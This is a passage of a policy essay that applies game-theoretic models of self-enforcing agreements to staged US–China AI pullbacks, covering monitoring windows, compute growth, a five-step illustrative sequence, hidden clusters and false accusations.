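The United States and China could at least start testing monitoring equipment together before they agree on any limits. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The Institute for Progress wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare means of verification. *US-China Verification of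 Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) compares checks based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, and calls for research that both countries could trust.

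## A worked sequence of AI pullbacks and the incentive to cheat at each step

Better monitoring detects cheating sooner. Whether that deters a government from cheating depends on what it could gain before detection and what it would lose afterwards. Both change with each step of an exchange, and in AI they also change as the number of chips grows.

### When keeping a promise pays

A party that considers only its own interest will keep its promise at a given step if

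gD ≤ V + P

Here *g* is a side's gain from each month of undetected cheating and *D* is the detection delay in months, so *gD* is its total gain before discovery. *V* is the value to that side of this step and all the later ones, which it loses on discovery because the other side takes back its latest step and cancels the rest. *P* is any further penalty, such as sanctions. If the cheating might never be discovered, *V* and *P* are multiplied by the probability of discovery. *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) gives much the same rule for any agreement without an outside enforcer: a party stops if and only if its current gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of continuing.

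Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers agree to give up a capability. Once both have given it up, the arrangement is worth 8 points to each. A developer that secretly keeps the capability gains 4 points a month, and discovery takes three months. There is no further penalty. They can give it up in one step, or in four equal steps with a wait of at least three months after each.

| | Gain until discovery | Value of what remains | Does it pay to comply? |
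|---|---|---|---|
| One large step | 12 | 8 | No |
| First small step | 3 | 8 | Yes |
| Second small step | 3 | 6 | Yes |
| Third small step | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| Fourth small step | 3 | 2 | No |

Dividing the exchange into four steps cuts the temptation to cheat at each step to a quarter, and in the early steps most of the reward is still to come. The fourth step fails because nothing follows it. It has the same problem as the single large step at a quarter of the size, with 3 points against 2 instead of 12 against 8. Dropping it would make the third step the last, and the exchange would unravel as the ten-slice one did.

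A lasting benefit worth one more point is enough to remove the incentive to cheat at all four small steps, whereas the single large step would need four more points. If cheating took six months to discover instead of three, even the small steps would need four more points.

Egypt's lasting benefit was American aid. Two AI powers would have to provide lasting benefits to each other, and each would have to cut them off promptly if the other cheated. China might value rented computing power, and the United States a steady supply of rare earths. They could also avoid having a last step by making the final restraint renewable every year.

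### What small steps can reveal

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, recommends dividing a bargain into small parts so that neither side risks much at once. He also points out that a bargain may have to refer to something observable instead of its real object, as when a firm pays a salesman for sales because it cannot measure effort. An AI agreement has the same difficulty, because the parties care about dangerous capabilities but can count only chips, days and training runs.

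Small steps also help each side learn what kind of partner it has. In Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment*, neither partner knows at first whether the other is inclined to betray it. The stakes start low and grow, and trustworthy partners can soon be told apart from untrustworthy ones. Trustworthy partners can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they were at first. A grant summary on Grantome, which uses arms reductions and troop withdrawals as examples, explains that the types separate because a party that would not benefit from long-term cooperation may cheat early, while the stakes are low.

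For the sequence to work, the first step has to be worth cheating on. A government that plans a breakout will keep a trivial promise and wait for a bigger opportunity. The Chinese and American promise to warn each other about AI accidents is useful, but keeping it would reveal little about either side's intentions.

Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) reaches a similar conclusion about costly signals and applies it to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Such signals can reassure a rival if trustworthy parties will take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. Suppose a developer that wants a joint slowdown would risk three months of its lead to get one, while a developer that plans to cheat would risk only one month. A six-week delay would then tell them apart, but a two-week delay would not. On those invented figures, Anthropic's postponement of its next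 training run was informative but its 14-day waiting period was not. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* reports that laboratory experiments on Kydd's model strongly supported the predicted direction of the effects. Players in a laboratory are not risking their country's security, though, so the results are weak evidence of how large the effects would be between governments.

The psychologist Charles Osgood had worked out a practical version in 1962, called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side begins alone. Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) says each step should be small and reversible enough to be safe, but large enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. If the adversary responds in kind, the next step can be bigger. The Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes Osgood's ground rules, which include announcing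 each step publicly, inviting the other side to reciprocate, and continuing the initiatives for a considerable time even without an immediate response.

In a June 1963 speech, President Kennedy announced a halt to American nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Within days the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ordered an end to the production of strategic bombers, and a test-ban treaty soon followed. By autumn the exchange was stalling. The Clinton St. Quarterly, drawing on the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, attributes this partly to the exchange's success, because the Soviets began offering initiatives of their own and Washington feared losing control of the process. Whether Kennedy was following Osgood is unclear. The Belfer Center article says Kennedy knew Osgood's book, but his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, recalled that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech.

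Anthropic's measures of November 2026 fit most of Osgood's rules. They were small, public and reversible, but they did not explicitly invite named rivals to do something specific in return. American antitrust law makes such an invitation risky for a company, but a government could issue one without that risk.

### Steps that nobody can take back

Osgood wanted reversible steps, but some concessions cannot be undone. *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) examines what happens when none can. In its model, two players each choose a level of cooperation in every period and can never lower it. This prevents either player from going back on its concessions, but it also removes the most obvious punishment for cheating, because the victim cannot withdraw its own earlier concessions and can only refuse to make more.

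Let *c* with a subscript be the level of cooperation in a given period, and let *π* be a player's payoff, which depends first on its own level and then on the other's. *δ* is the weight a player gives to the next period relative to this one. Nobody cheats if, in every period *t*,

π(cₜ₋₁, cₜ)/(1 − δ) ≤ π(cₜ, cₜ) + δπ(cₜ₊₁, cₜ₊₁) + …

The left-hand side is the value of skipping this period's increase in cooperation while the other player makes it, after which both stay at their current levels forever. The right-hand side is the value of continuing. Only future increases can deter the players from cheating, so there must always be another one to come, and cooperation keeps rising without ever reaching its limit.

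With smooth payoffs, that limit is below the ideal level, however patient the players are. Near the ideal, one more joint step adds almost nothing to a player's payoff, but the player still saves a noticeable amount by skipping its own step. In one of Lockwood and Thomas's examples, the ideal level is 1 and *δ* is 0.8. The best path the players can sustain starts at 0.4, rises to 0.5, 0.56 and 0.59, and gradually approaches 0.8.

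The first step in that example is by far the largest, which seems to contradict Watson, but Lockwood and Thomas's players already know each other's motives and have nothing to learn from a cautious start. Washington and Beijing don't know each other's motives, so they have reason to begin with a modest test. If both pass it, later steps need not all be as small.

Lockwood and Thomas mention disarmament as a case where steps are very costly to reverse, because complex weapons are hard to rebuild. Deleting a model's weights would be similar, if anyone could prove that no copy remained. Most other AI pullbacks are easy to reverse, which makes them weaker commitments but gives each side something to take back if the other cheats.

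### A pause with a clock

Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that in AI, a month of cheating would gain more the later it happened, whereas the exchange so far has kept that gain constant. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leader and a follower that both stop improving their models for 36 months but continue their safety research. The gap between their models stays the same, but their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that secretly resumes work late in the pause has far more chips than one that cheats on the first day, so it catches up in less time.

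The follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. This is because it gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and as it draws closer there is less left to copy. In a simplified version with constant research speed, the catch-up time is

ln(1 + u)/d

where *d* is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and *u* is the ratio of copying to the follower's own research at the start. A follower six months behind that needs 12 months to catch up has a *u* of about 3.9.

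In the full model, a secret advance that begins on the first day takes 12 months to catch up with the leader. One that begins after a year takes 8.61 months, and one that begins after two years takes 5.74 months. The response window is this catch-up time minus any time the leader needs to restart.

Gan then asks whether the two countries would keep such an agreement. The leader's payoff comes first in each box.

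| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

These payoffs come from assumed values. Each country values survival at 1 and full control over the outcome at 4, and expects half of that control if both pause or both advance. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each country's payoff is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5.

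This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the agreement needs monitoring. The monitoring has to be good enough to make a breakout unattractive, and cheap enough that both countries still prefer the agreement to a race. If cheating would produce *m* findings a month on average, and the response window is *w* months, both conditions hold when

ln(2.2/1.5)/w ≤ m ≤ 1.5/27

Compared with a race, a successful breakout is worth 2.2 more and mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more. Each unit of *m* is assumed to lower each country's payoff by 27. The right-hand side stays at about 0.056, while the left-hand side grows as the window shrinks. The two sides are equal at a window of 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

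After 18.9 months of the pause, the follower's window has shrunk to that length. From then on, enough monitoring to deter a breakout would cost more than the agreement is worth, and both countries would rather race.

| Change to the example | Catch-up time needed, in months | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
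| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never |
| Restarting takes a month | 7.89 | 14.8 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |

Matched safety research helps because it makes honest cooperation safer, and so more valuable, without speeding up a breakout. With half-price monitoring, cooperation does not break down at month 31.8. By then the follower would need at least the rest of the pause to catch up, so the leader's scheduled restart would come first and the game no longer applies.

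### How far to trust the dates

All these figures are illustrative. Gan states that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, so 18.9 months is not a forecast of how long a real agreement would last. It is more dependable to conclude that, whatever the payoffs, a pause becomes harder to protect if computing power keeps growing and nothing else changes. Gan treats that growth as given, but an agreement could slow it by limiting new data centres.

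Deterrence in the model also gives limited protection against a government that cheats anyway. At the start of the pause, a 32 per cent chance of catching a breakout in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but it leaves a 68 per cent chance that cheating would succeed. Reducing that to 10 per cent would require about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate the two countries are willing to pay for.

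Another assumption is that the follower gains something valuable by overtaking a paused leader. If the follower in Gan's example cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months, the leader still reaches the most advanced stage first, in month 39.6. The breakout therefore matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example for a cyber attack. A government that cares only about who reaches the most advanced stage first would have much less to fear from a breakout.

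The threat to restart also has to be believable. It is in the example, because a race is worth 1.0 to the victim and waiting only 0.6. But in Gan's wider scenario, a race has an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, so the leader would rather wait than restart in response to a breakout, and no amount of monitoring could deter one. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, so the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, and cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4. A government that thinks a race would probably kill everyone may therefore struggle to make its threat to restart believable.

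The model's largest omission is the security risk of openness. Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not what inspectors might reveal to a rival, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. This risk could easily decide whether cooperation is possible, because by Gan's figures, cooperation would be ruled out from the first day if monitoring took about three quarters more resources. The model also leaves out false findings, repeated renewals and the effect of a pause on investment in chips. Renewals could make an agreement easier to sustain, while false findings would probably make it harder.

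### Rewarding the follower without speeding it up

The more alike the two countries are, the less time each has to respond. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. At the baseline cost of monitoring, an agreement is impossible, but it can at least begin if monitoring costs half as much. If the two countries have equal models, either one takes the lead as soon as it secretly advances. Gan finds that they can cooperate for 12.4 months if a cheater needs a 12-month lead to win, but cannot start cooperating if a six-month lead is enough.

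How long cooperation can last also depends on the share of control each country expects from a race. If the leader expects half, cooperation can last until month 18.9. That falls to month 10.8 if the leader expects 55 per cent and to month 2.9 at 60 per cent, because the follower has less to gain from cooperating and is more tempted to break out. If the follower expects 55 per cent, cooperation can last until month 25.7.

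China's share of the benefits therefore has to be large enough to keep it in the agreement, but it should not include chips for research, which would leave the United States less time to respond if China cheated. It would be better to let China rent chips that can run models for customers but can't be linked to train large ones.

Gan assumes that the follower has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that window also shrinks as computing power grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive, it becomes shorter than the leader's window and the agreement lasts only 12.4 months. American officials tend to worry about a Chinese breakout, but China's doubts about the United States could end an agreement sooner.

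### Five steps, as an illustration

The sequence below illustrates how staged AI pullbacks might work. Its numbers are invented, and no government has proposed it. The monitor is a small body that both governments appoint and fund equally, with evaluators inside the companies.

| Step | Pullback | Return commitment | Check | Waiting period | Rule for reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | American developers stop releasing models that help strangers make biological weapons | Chinese developers do the same and stop publishing the weights of such models | Anyone can test public models | 2 months | Either side may resume after 30 days' notice |
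| 2 | American developers wait 30 days before using a new model for AI research | Chinese developers match the wait, and both countries declare their large data centres | Evaluators read the records of computing jobs | 3 months | The wait ends for both if either shuts out the evaluators |
| 3 | Chinese developers cap the compute they use for automated AI research | American developers accept the same cap, and the United States allows rentals of chips that cannot train large models | Evaluators read job records and inspect the rented chips | 4 months | If the monitor confirms a breach, the other side may end its part within a day |
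| 4 | American developers train nothing larger than their largest model so far | Chinese developers stop at half that size | Inspectors read randomly chosen chips and training records, and each country uses its own satellites | 6 months | If the monitor confirms a breach, the other side may train one larger model |
| 5 | Both countries keep their ceilings for a year | The United States raises China's ceiling slightly and keeps the rentals going, and China guarantees rare-earth supplies | As in step 4, with a yearly recount of chips | 1 year | The ceilings lapse unless both renew them |

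The United States goes first in steps 1, 2 and 4 because it is ahead and can give up some of its lead. If that lead is six months and China fails to match the first 30-day wait, the United States loses about a sixth of its lead. China goes first in step 3, just before it gets the rented chips.

Each waiting period should be longer than the monitor needs to find a likely breach. Over step 4's six months, inspectors would have to read 40 chips a month instead of 20 to have a 90 per cent chance of catching the company with 1,000 secretly used chips.

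The temptation to cheat is weakest at step 1, where a breach would be public and would gain only customers. At step 2, a party that cheats gets up to a month's head start with each new model. At step 3, it can disguise research as customer service, so the evaluators need to understand what they are reading. It has the most to gain at step 4. Step 5 would be the least likely to hold if it were the last, but the rentals, the rising ceiling and the rare earths all give the parties a reason to renew the agreement.

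Under this timetable, training above the ceilings stops nine months after the sequence begins. The first year of step 5 ends 18 months after that stop, just within Gan's limit of 18.9 months. A second year would end 30 months after the stop, which in Gan's example is possible with half-price monitoring but not with matched safety research alone. The comparison is rough because Gan's pause freezes both countries, while this one lets China keep improving. Raising China's ceiling gives Beijing a reason to stay but narrows the gap that protects Washington, so the two governments would have to take the monitoring into account when agreeing on the size of each increase.

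### A hidden cluster

Suppose China leaves 10,000 H100s off its declaration and uses them to start a forbidden training run a year after the ceilings take effect. Ten months later, an American satellite or an informant exposes the chips.

Discovering cheating after ten months would be soon enough if it began on the first day of Gan's pause, because the follower needs 12 months to catch up. If it began a year later, the follower would need only 8.61 months, and the discovery would come too late. A detection deadline fixed at the start would therefore become too long. The real danger would probably develop more slowly, since Gan's follower resumes its entire programme and a hidden cluster would contain only some of a country's chips. Even so, the monitor's deadline for finding hidden sites should get shorter every year, and step 4 should not begin until the two governments can account for nearly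 all the large clusters.

If the United States cheats, China is in a worse position. An American government that discovers a Chinese cluster in time can restart while it is still ahead, but a Chinese government that discovers an American one has to restart from behind with fewer chips, and permission to train one larger model does little to make up for that. *P* would have to be larger to deter the United States.

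A deposit could enlarge it, like the last third of Sinai that Israel kept until 1982. The United States could place a stock of advanced chips in a neutral country, and the monitor would release them to China if it confirmed an American breach. Washington would dislike the idea, partly because the release would strengthen China just as the agreement collapsed.

### An advance within the limits

Now suppose a Chinese developer discovers a training method that needs only a quarter of the usual computation. It keeps to the ceiling, declares every chip and answers the evaluators' questions truthfully. China's ceiling is half the American one, but the developer's next model could still match one trained by the old method with twice the computation the American ceiling allows.

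The compliance condition doesn't help here, because both sides are obeying the rules and the monitor would correctly report that. Schelling's advice to write a bargain around something observable carries this risk, because the ceiling limits computation while the parties care about what the models can do.

The agreement therefore needs a trigger based on results. If a new model scored well above an agreed level, both sides could stop large training runs while the monitor worked out how much more efficient the new method is. The monitor would then lower both ceilings by that factor without revealing the method. If either side refused the lower ceiling, step 4 would lapse.

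A developer that expects this will be tempted to keep its discovery quiet or make its model do badly in the tests. Letting it keep the model it has already trained would give it some reason to be open. The leader can accept this exemption more easily than the follower. If an American developer makes the discovery, China falls further behind without any breach of the rules, and may demand a higher ceiling to compensate. If a Chinese developer makes it, most of the American lead could disappear before the monitor has finished its calculation. Washington would then want the trigger set low, and Beijing would want it set high until its own developers had caught up.

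### A false accusation

An American satellite could detect heat from a Chinese cold store for fish, and officials in Washington could mistake the building for a secret cluster. *A theory of self-enforcing agreements* (Telser, 1987) describes arrangements in which no third party decides whether a violation has occurred or whether it was deliberate, and the only remedy is to end the agreement. Under such an arrangement, this mistake could end the whole exchange.

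Mistakes like this would be common. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that China is cheating, and that in any month cheating has a 3 per cent chance of causing an alarm and innocent activity has a 2 per cent chance. The 3 per cent figure is roughly what Gan's agreement needs at the start. An innocent country then has a 52 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in three years, and when an alarm sounds, China is innocent about six times in seven. Both sides would need to know this before the first alarm, because a government that assumes every alarm is real will restart training at once.

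A safer rule would let the accuser withhold its next step immediately but require it to keep to the steps it has already taken until the monitor reports. Inspectors could visit within 48 hours, as they do in Sinai, and report within ten days. But in Gan's model, a month's delay before restarting brings the last possible date of cooperation forward by about four months, so a ten-day delay would bring it forward by somewhat more than one month.

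The rule protects the follower more than the leader. Without it, Washington could accuse China and cut off the rented chips the next day, with almost no harm to itself. The rentals should therefore continue during the ten days. China could also misuse accusations, to get inspectors into American laboratories or to claim the deposit of chips. Each government might have four challenge visits a year and lose one of the next year's whenever an accusation proved false. A government that had used up its visits could still monitor the other side by satellite, but it could not demand another visit until the new year.
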